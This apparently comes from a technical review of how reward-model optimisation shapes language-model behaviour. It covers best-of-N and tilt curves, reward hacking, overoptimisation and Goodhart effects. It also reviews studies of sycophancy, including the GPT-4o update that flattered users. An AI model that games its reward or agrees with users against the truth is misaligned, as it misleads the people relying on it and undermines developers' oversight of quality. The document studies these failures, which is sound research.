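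The theorem gives only a maximum number of turns, because selection can smooth out a turn in Q. Suppose the share of responses with a property climbs from 0% at the lowest scores to 100% at the 10th percentile, then declines steadily to 0% at the top. Half of the base policy's responses have the property. Best-of-2 lowers the share to 37%, and it keeps falling as N grows, so the best-of-N curve has no peak even though Q does.

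### Four kinds of curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sorts best-of-N curves into four cases, according to whether Q slopes up or down at its lower and upper ends. The cases are named for improvement and harm because the paper is about true reward, but the same shapes can occur for any property. The curves in the muscle example consist of steps, so the table uses the directions of the first and last steps instead of slopes.

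| Case | First and last steps of Q | Example | Share at N = 1, 4, 16, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | up, up | Explained correction | 5%, 19%, 56%, 96% |
| Reward hacking | up, down | Agreement | 50%, 77%, 44%, 4% |
| Reward grokking | down, up | Correction of either kind | 50%, 23%, 56%, 96% |
| Immediate decline | down, down | Bare correction | 45%, 4%, under 1%, under 1% |

All four cases can therefore occur for one prompt under one reward model. In the grokking case, a developer who tested only N = 4 would conclude that selection suppresses corrections, even though almost every answer at N = 64 is a correction.

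The four cases cover every possibility only if Q turns at most once. Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that would remove this condition. It says that under best-of-N, any bounded true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This conflicts with the shape theorem, which allows more turns when Q has more, and a direct calculation gives a counterexample. Suppose a property is present in every response between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, but nowhere else. Its share is 40% at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000, so it turns twice. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

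Averaging over prompts can add reversals even when each prompt's curve is simple. Suppose the property occurs between the 50th and 90th percentiles on one prompt and in the top 0.1% on another. The share rises and then falls on the first prompt and only rises on the second. The average over both prompts is 20%, 30%, 3% and 32%, half of each figure above. This average reverses twice, although the first prompt's curve reverses only once and the second's never does.

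The slope test can also give the wrong answer. The property that peaked at the 10th percentile has an upward slope at the bottom of Q and a downward slope at the top, so the test would predict that its share rises and then falls as N increases. The share only falls, because the turning point would be at an N below 1 and best-of-N starts at N = 1.

### What a test at small N can miss

The higher the relevant responses are on the reward scale, the larger N must be before a reversal shows. Suppose two quantile curves are identical except in the top fraction d. Best-of-N can give different results for them only when the winner comes from that fraction, which has probability 1 − (1−d)^N. For a yes-or-no property, the shares of winners with the property can differ by at most this probability, which never exceeds N × d. Gui, Shao and colleagues conclude that a defect confined to the top fraction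 d stays essentially invisible until N is near 1/d. If d is 0.1%, the difference is at most 1 percentage point at N = 10, 9.5 points at N = 100 and 63 points at N = 1,000.

A hypothetical reward model seems to favour politeness. The lowest-scoring 45% of responses are rude and the rest are polite, except for the top 1 in 100,000, which are also rude. When the highest-scoring of N responses is chosen, the share of polite answers is 55% at N = 1, 99.9% at N = 100 and still 99% at N = 1,000. It then falls to 37% at N = 100,000 and to 0.005% at N = 1,000,000. A developer who took measurements only at ordinary values of N would have no reason to expect the reversal.

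No finite test can rule out such a fall. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that for any quantile curve and any maximum N, there is another curve that gives best-of-N results as close as you like up to that N, but under which the property eventually returns to its base average. To settle whether a behaviour will be more or less common at large N, a developer who has tested only small N also needs evidence about the highest-scoring responses, or a reason to think that the property and the reward are related in the same way there as among the responses already tested.

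The exponential tilt can make a rare group of high-scoring responses common without the impractical number of draws that best-of-N would need. Suppose a fraction d of responses score L points above all the others, which have equal scores. Under the tilt, the odds of getting one of the high-scoring responses are d/(1−d) × exp(beta × L). If d is 1 in 100,000 and L is 3, they make up half of all responses at a beta of about 3.8. Best-of-N would need about 69,000 draws per question to return one of them half the time.

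Reversals were rare at practical values of N, up to 32, in tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues. They examined how selection with 13 learned reward models affected correctness on five tasks, using a public dataset from 2024 with 32 responses per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations of model and task showed a clear rise followed by a fall. That was Eurus-RM-7B on a set of programming problems called MBPP+, where correctness peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.0). With three other reward models, correctness on MBPP+ fell from the first extra draw. The results don't rule out more reversals at higher N.

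A second experiment shows how much the result can depend on the highest-scoring answers. The researchers generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the reward model Tulu-3 8B in different formats. When the model received both question and answer, correctness peaked at N = 64, and the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance. When it received only the answers, correctness peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower by N = 256. The pool of answers was the same in both cases, but the share of correct answers among the top-scoring 1% was 5.4 points above the problem's average when the question was included and 3.1 points below it when the question was left out.

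The missing question may not have caused the reversal. When the researchers replaced the question with a fixed placeholder but kept the usual chat format, they found no significant drop, so the change of format may have mattered more. In the answer-only format, a developer who stopped testing at N = 4 would have seen only the improvement.

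## Sycophancy: from biased comparisons to more agreement

A reward model learns its scores from raters' choices, so if optimising the reward makes a model more sycophantic, the raters' preferences may be the cause. Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias in those choices produces a reward that favours agreement. Experiments on human comparisons, reward models and whole training runs give some idea of how often this happens in practice.

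### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Suppose again that a user thinks muscle turns into fat. A comparison between two agreeing answers shows which kind of agreement raters like, but only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one shows whether they favour agreement over correction. Shapira and colleagues call these *mixed pairs*. Their *mixed-pair bias statistic* is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

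Here P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response in a mixed pair, meaning one agreeing and one correcting response. The average is over all mixed pairs, weighted by how often the base policy would produce each response.

In the original muscle example, the rewards were 3 for warm agreement, 1 for curt agreement, 2 for warm correction and 0 for curt correction. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula with those rewards would choose as follows.

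| Mixed pair | Share of mixed pairs | Chance that a rater prefers agreement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement, warm correction | 16% | 73% | 1 |
| Warm agreement, curt correction | 24% | 95% | 3 |
| Curt agreement, warm correction | 24% | 27% | −1 |
| Curt agreement, curt correction | 36% | 73% | 1 |

The weighted average of the log-odds is 1, so B is 1, the same as the mean reward gap in that example. The two match whenever the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, because training with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores then makes every score gap equal to the log-odds that raters choose one response over the other. The mean reward gap is the average of these score gaps over mixed pairs, and B is the average of the corresponding log-odds.

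The mean reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive (Theorem 4 in the paper). When the gap is positive, a weak exponential tilt makes agreement more common on that prompt.

B can be positive both for users who believe a claim and for users who reject it, because raters may favour whichever answer agrees with the user. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate would not remove this bias.

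### Winning most comparisons is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that simply counting how often raters prefer agreement can mislead, because a few comparisons that agreement loses heavily lower the average log-odds much more than they lower the win rate.

Suppose all corrections are equally good, 80% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 20% are so badly written that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 3.89, or about −0.10, so the learned reward is lower on average for agreement.

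Their proof allows agreement to win any share of comparisons below 100%, but the higher shares require implausible raters. If agreement wins 60% of mixed pairs, B can be negative only if, for some pairs, raters choose the agreeing answer less than about once in 50 comparisons. At 75%, the threshold is about once in 50,000, and at 90% it is about once in 10^19, which an occasional misclick would rule out. The win rate is therefore most likely to mislead when raters are fairly evenly split.

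Even then, a negative B may be weak evidence of what optimisation will do. In the example with a 56% win rate, suppose half of the base policy's answers agree. The tilt lowers agreement only while beta is below about 0.06. At beta = 1 it raises agreement to 65%, because most agreeing answers outscore every correction, and best-of-2 also raises it to 65%.

### When no set of scores fits the raters

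Theorem 4 requires raters' log-odds to add up. If raters prefer X to Y with log-odds of 1 and Y to Z with log-odds of 2, they must prefer X to Z with log-odds of 3. Cyclic preferences, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, violate this condition, and B and the mean reward gap can then have opposite signs.

Shapira and colleagues construct such a case with four responses. Two of them, a and b, agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. The average log-odds favour agreement (B = 0.316), mainly because b beats d so heavily. But the base policy produces c three times as often as d, so the fit gives more weight to b's loss against c. The fitted scores are 0.024 for b and 0.145 for c, and the mean reward gap is −0.066. Weakly optimising this reward would therefore make agreement rarer.

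Theorem 5 limits how far the two can diverge:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1−δ))

Here ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and every true and fitted probability on those pairs lies between δ and 1−δ. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 3 percentage points, the gap is positive whenever B is above 0.33. Raters who preferred agreement 58% of the time in every mixed pair would produce a B of about that size.

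The guarantee weakens quickly when some choices are lopsided or the fit is poor. In the case with four responses, δ is 0.02 and the average error is about 17 points, so B would have to exceed about 9. Checking ε for real raters would require repeated ratings of the same pairs.

### Do raters favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may like an answer because it feels supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the mistaken belief and reward the answer that confirms it. Shared beliefs should matter most when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that having people rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic rewards and models than having other people rate them. They did not test this conjecture. A direct test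 would have both groups rate the same answers to the same prompts.

Existing comparisons show some preference for agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

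Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful responses. The regression estimates the effect of agreement with the other features held fixed, whereas optimisation selects on all of them together. If agreeing responses are also less truthful, raters' preference for truth could outweigh their preference for agreement, and optimisation would make agreement rarer.

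Agreeing with the user is also often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with users' claims, and whether those claims were valid. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
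|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters may therefore reward unwarranted agreement in one setting and penalise it in another.

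Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its 23.4-point difference is consistent with the conjecture about prompt authors. But HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers played the user, has the larger difference over all claims. The datasets also contain different questions and responses, so comparing them can't show whether the conjecture is correct.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons. They suggest that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

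Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user because they can't tell that those answers are wrong. For each of 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues gave crowdworkers a persuasive answer that endorsed it and another that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers had no internet access and had not written the prompts. They generally preferred the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was severe because each persuasive answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 under a preference model.

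### Do reward models favour it?

Sharma and colleagues also scored the answers with the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The preference model had been trained on a mix of human and AI judgments. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher than a correction without an explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement scored higher 45% of the time.

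Reward models therefore usually score bare corrections lowest, agreement higher, and explained corrections highest. In the earlier example with that order, agreement peaked at N = 4 and then fell. Whether a reward model favours agreement depends heavily on which corrections the agreement is compared with.

Shapira and colleagues measured mean reward gaps on many more prompts, using questions from SycophancyEval, the test set Sharma and colleagues released. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first.

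Three open reward models scored the responses: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and on slightly more when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for all three models.

Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, but this count doesn't include the size of the gaps. If agreement scored 2 points higher on 35% of prompts and 0.5 points lower on the rest, it would score 0.375 points higher on average. The count alone is therefore not enough to predict whether optimisation would raise or lower sycophancy across the whole set.

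Telling a model to support the user may also make it write with more warmth or confidence. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the measured gap may come from differences in style.

A few prompts don't fit the definition of sycophancy well. In one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the templates, the user suggests the correct answer.

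The three reward models are small, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all build on language models from 2023 or earlier. Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often use much larger reward models. Similar results across these three don't establish how common positive gaps are in current reward models.

### What best-of-N does to agreement

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gaps predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to responses from a separate instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. The paper's text gives the directions of these trends but not their sizes.

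The test is informative because the gaps came from responses that other models had written under instruction, yet they predicted the direction of selection's effect on this model's own responses. If the gap and the effect had been measured on the same responses, much of this result would have followed arithmetically from the covariance rule.

This also makes the difference in style less of a problem for prediction. If the reward models scored warmth higher, warmth must have accompanied agreement in the Llama model's responses too. The test still can't show that the reward models scored agreement itself higher.

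Sharma and colleagues had earlier obtained mixed results with best-of-N. They measured three forms of sycophancy:

- *Feedback sycophancy* is giving more positive feedback on a text when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it.
- *Answer sycophancy* is changing an answer to fit the one that the user suggests.
- *Mimicry sycophancy* is repeating a user's mistake, for example by discussing John Donne's poem "Song" as if Sylvia Plath had written it.

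They sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected among them with the Claude 2 preference model. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as the number of responses to choose from increased to 32, even though this preference model had often scored agreement highly in the test on misconceptions.

Best-of-N sampling could have reduced sycophancy further. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each dialogue that the preference model scored, best-of-N consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The candidate responses were the same with and without this request, so the difference must have come from the scores.

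They also instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic and used the preference model to choose the best of 4,096 responses to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses still endorsed the mistake. A scorer that always ranked truthful responses first would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of cases in which none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the helpful-only model had produced a truthful response, but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

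### What training does to agreement

Researchers suspected that RLHF caused sycophancy before they had much evidence. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions on politics, philosophy and language research, each preceded by a user's introduction that described their views. Models trained with RLHF tended to choose the answer that matched those views, and to do so more often the larger they were. But tests of trained models can't by themselves show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

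Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy both increased, although mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-N with the same preference model. The two tests started from different models, so the correlation between agreement and reward may have differed between their responses. Training also covered its own mix of prompts, and what a model learns on one prompt can change how it responds to others.

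Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed it if the preference model had strongly penalised sycophancy.

In a simpler comparison, Shapira and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model against a public checkpoint trained from it with PPO. The PPO checkpoint was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is surprising if the reward favoured correction on most prompts, as the three measured reward models did. The reward may have favoured sycophancy by large margins on a minority of prompts, the checkpoint may have been trained with a different reward from those measured, or learning may have carried over between prompts. One pair of checkpoints isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

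Experimenters can test whether the reward causes a change by varying the reward and keeping the rest of training the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, using a language model as the judge. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one scoring guide that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite. One guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

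After 1,000 steps of GRPO, models trained with the guides that rewarded these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, against 36.9% for models trained with the opposite guides. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000, as expected if stronger optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward.

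This is good evidence that the reward caused the difference, because only the scoring guide varied within each pair. But the effect was small, at 3 points, even though the values were chosen to produce one, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. The experiment also had no human raters, so it tests only the step from reward to behaviour, not the step from raters to reward.

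### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

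The covariance rule shows how such a change could turn a decrease in agreement into an increase, even if neither reward becomes more biased. The covariance of agreement with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the separate covariances. Suppose agreement's covariance is −0.2 with the primary reward and +0.3 with the user ratings. With weights of 70% and 30%, the total is −0.05, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. With equal weights, the total is +0.05, so weak optimisation increases agreement.

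Users who press the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias. The episode fits their conjecture, but OpenAI's account includes no comparison with other raters.

OpenAI's account also doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. The update included changes to memory and fresher data as well, and in what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says each change "may have played a part." In a shorter statement on 29 April, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI more plainly blamed having "focused too much on short-term feedback." To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to train versions with and without each change and publish the results.

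The account gives more detail on why OpenAI missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and released the model anyway. The A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so they can share the bias of a reward built from the same ratings.

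### Does preference training usually raise sycophancy?

Open models allow a more direct check, because some developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such model families before and after preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and SmolLM3 used a related method. Each cell gives the sycophancy score before and after preference training.

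| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. On the opinion test, which reuses questions from Perez and colleagues, the models already agreed about 72% of the time before any instruction training, and 80 to 92% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came in a final stage that used verifiable rewards.

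These results count against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these models. They are consistent with the covariance rule, which allows preference training to raise or lower a behaviour. But models that had undergone preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found at the earlier stage may have come from other companies' preference training.

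*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect for OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The researchers retrained the model on separate parts of its preference data. Training on pairs judged by a GPT model produced less than half the effect of the full dataset. Training on pairs made by *delta learning*, which treats a stronger model's response as better than a weaker model's, produced a larger effect than the full dataset. Delta-learning pairs also made Tülu 3 significantly more sycophantic than its original checkpoint.

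These runs changed the preference data but kept the same starting model, so they are stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of published checkpoints. They also show that a preference for agreement need not come from people. In delta learning, nobody compares the two responses, so a model can learn to agree just because the stronger model agrees with users more often than the weaker one.

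Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 base and post-trained checkpoints, argues that the rate at which models change their answers mixes how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's objection lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1. A model that gave that answer a 60% probability would drop to 36% and usually switch, while one that started at 95% would drop only to 87% and usually keep its answer. Training that made the model more confident would therefore lower the measured rate even if users' claims influenced it as much as before.

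Rates also vary widely among more recent commercial models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 prompts designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the prompt raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This increase involved no further training, so a user who sees a model become more agreeable can't assume its developer has changed the reward.

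## When the property is true quality: overoptimisation

The covariance rule covers any property, including the true reward, which is the quality that developers trained the reward model to measure. As selection strengthens, the true reward usually rises with the proxy reward at first. *Overoptimisation* is the range of selection strength in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

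Let R be a response's true reward and S its proxy reward. The error is the difference between them:

S = R + error

The effect of selection on R depends on how the error varies among the responses to a prompt. Errors unrelated to quality usually only reduce the improvement in R, but errors that are larger on bad responses, or occasionally enormous, can undo it entirely.

### When even weak selection lowers quality

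Under a weak exponential tilt, R changes at a rate proportional to its covariance with the proxy reward, which has two parts:

Cov(R, S) = Var(R) + Cov(R, error)

The variance of R is never negative, so R falls from the start only if Cov(R, error) is below −Var(R). For a reward model that ignored quality altogether, Cov(R, error) would equal −Var(R). R therefore falls from the start only if the model scores worse responses higher on average.

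Suppose half of the answers to a question are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. Var(R) is 0.25. If the reward model overrates every wrong answer by 0.5, Cov(R, error) is −0.125. Right answers still score 1 and wrong answers score 0.5, so selection favours the right answers. If the reward model overrates every wrong answer by 1.5, the covariance is −0.375 and selection favours the wrong answers.

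Reward scores have no natural unit, and doubling them all would change the errors. It would not change the sign of Cov(R, S).

### Errors that only waste selection

In the most benign case, R and the error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), so S has a variance of 2. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the response that best-of-16 picks has an average proxy reward of 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. R and the error contribute equally to the variance of S, so the true reward rises by an average of 1.25 and the other 1.25 is error.

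Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent normal variables:

average R at score s = mean of R + (s − mean of S) × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(error))

They call the shortfall *regressional Goodhart*, a term from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The fraction is positive, so R keeps rising with the proxy reward however strong the selection is. At N = 1,000 in the example, the proxy reward is 4.58 and the true reward is 2.29.

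A developer who expected a true reward of 2.50 from best-of-16 would get less, but halving every score would correct the estimate without changing any ranking. The scores would then be *calibrated*, meaning that responses with a given score have that true reward on average. If a rule selects on calibrated scores alone, the average true reward of the selected responses equals their average score, so the two rise together. Overoptimisation therefore requires that, somewhere along the scale, responses with higher scores have lower true reward on average, which rescaling cannot fix without changing the ranking.

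### What the error's tail does

With a large N, the winner has an extreme score, which it may owe to quality or to a large error. Suppose again that half of the answers are correct and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. To reach a score of s, a correct answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong answer needs an error of s. If the errors don't depend on correctness, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

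base odds × (density of the error at s − 1) / (density of the error at s)

The table gives the resulting chance for four kinds of error. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink by a constant factor per unit. Student's t has *heavy* tails, which shrink more slowly than any exponential.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
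| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% | 51% |
| Normal, but standard deviation 2 for wrong answers | 67% | 14% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

As N grows, the winner's score rises, which corresponds to moving right across the table. A wrong answer needs one more point of error than a correct answer to reach the same score. With normal errors, the larger error becomes relatively less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, the extra point always makes the error about 2.7 times less likely, so the chance that the winner is correct levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a very high score is almost no evidence either way, and the chance returns to 50%.

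Gui, Shao and colleagues prove these three outcomes for any bounded true reward R with independent errors. Under best-of-N, R approaches its maximum when the errors are normal, levels off below the maximum when they are Laplace, and returns to its starting mean when they have heavy tails. The tail of the error distribution therefore determines where the quantile curve from the previous sections ends.

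In the last row of the table, errors have no heavy tail but vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones. Wrong answers therefore always dominate at high enough scores, even though correct answers score higher on average. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of true reward, best-of-N converges to that level. If that level is low, strong selection does worse than picking a response at random.

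When the errors have heavy tails, the decline can start early. For half-correct answers and Student's t errors, they calculate that correctness peaks at N = 5 with 1 degree of freedom, N = 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes where these peaks occur.

If a reward model makes normally distributed errors on 99.9% of responses and heavy-tailed errors on the other 0.1%, that 0.1% will supply nearly all of the most extreme scores, and R will eventually return to its mean as optimisation increases. Making the heavy-tailed errors rarer delays this but doesn't prevent it.

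The researchers also show that if the error is independent and the logarithm of its density is concave, as with normal and Laplace errors, more selection can never lower R, whatever the distribution of true rewards. For any other independent error distribution, some distribution of true rewards makes higher scores worse somewhere on the scale.

They checked the theory in simulations with N up to 512 and true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, R clearly declined at all six levels of correlation between R and S, from 0.5 to 0.95. A higher correlation made the decline later and smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. With 30 degrees of freedom, R rose all the way to N = 512,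 although the theory predicts that it eventually returns to the mean there too.

In another set of simulations, errors were largest on the worst responses. R fell by as much as 1.94, which is more than the distance from its starting mean to the best possible reward, so it must have ended below where it started. The correlation between R and S isn't enough to rule out such a failure. At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but R still declined.

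### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had earlier linked Goodhart's law to the tail of the error. They keep only the top fraction α of options by the measure and examine how the goal and the measure correlate among those options as α shrinks. In a *weak* Goodhart effect, this correlation goes to zero, and further optimisation is useless. In a *strong* one, it becomes negative, and further optimisation is harmful. In an *infinite* one, the average of the goal falls without limit.

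They find a weak effect when the errors are exponential and the goal is bounded, and a strong effect when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. With normal errors the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. They estimate that it stays usefully positive as long as the selected fraction α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. An overall correlation of 0.95 between the goal and the measure therefore allows selecting the top 1%.

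For thicker tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than ε. Under this rule, selecting the top 1% would require an overall correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be much too strict. At a correlation of 0.95, it would allow selection no narrower than the top 33%, but in the simulation with 2.5 degrees of freedom, best-of-32 gave the best result at that correlation, and its winner typically lies in the top 3%.

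In their infinite case, the error is no longer independent of the goal. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are thicker where the goal is low. A developer who checked only the average and variance would find nothing wrong.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more closely. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the measure has a high value m, the average goal is about

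m × (Var(R) + Cov(R, error)) / (Var(R) + Var(error) + 2 × Cov(R, error))

They call this case *benign* if the error varies less than the goal. The correlation among top options still vanishes, but the goal rises without limit, so a vanishing correlation alone doesn't show that optimisation has stopped helping.

The numerator is again Cov(R, S), so for jointly normal variables, the test for weak selection gives the direction in which the true reward changes at every selection strength. The numerator can't be negative if the error varies less than the true reward, but it can be if the error varies more. Suppose the variances are 1 for R and 4 for the error, with a covariance of −1.5. S has a variance of 2, as in the benign example, and best-of-16 again raises the proxy reward by 2.50, but the true reward falls by 0.62. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so we can't tell the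 cases apart from the scores alone.

Majka and El-Mhamdi note that, at a given value of the measure, a negative covariance between the goal and the measure's error implies a higher goal value. Under best-of-N, a negative covariance can instead lead to a lower goal value, because it also shrinks the spread of the scores. If R has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.56, best-of-16 raises R by 1.18 when their covariance is −0.5 and by 1.66 when it is +0.5.

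Their second example shows that lighter tails aren't always safer. In it, worse options tend to have larger errors, and the goal falls towards its minimum of zero as the measure rises. If the density of the error falls as the cube of its size, doubling the threshold on the measure cuts the average goal to about a quarter. With a lighter tail, where the density falls as the fourth power, the average goal drops to about an eighth. Extreme errors are rarer with the lighter tail, and in this example only very bad options can produce them.

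### Why a KL penalty need not help

The KL penalty in RLHF, whose exact solution is the exponential tilt, is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If R and the error are independent, the tilt's weight splits into two factors:

exp(beta × S) = exp(beta × R) × exp(beta × error)

The second factor is unrelated to R, so it cancels when we average R under the tilt. The average is therefore the same as if the developer had tilted by the true reward, and it rises with beta. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if both parts have light tails and R has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

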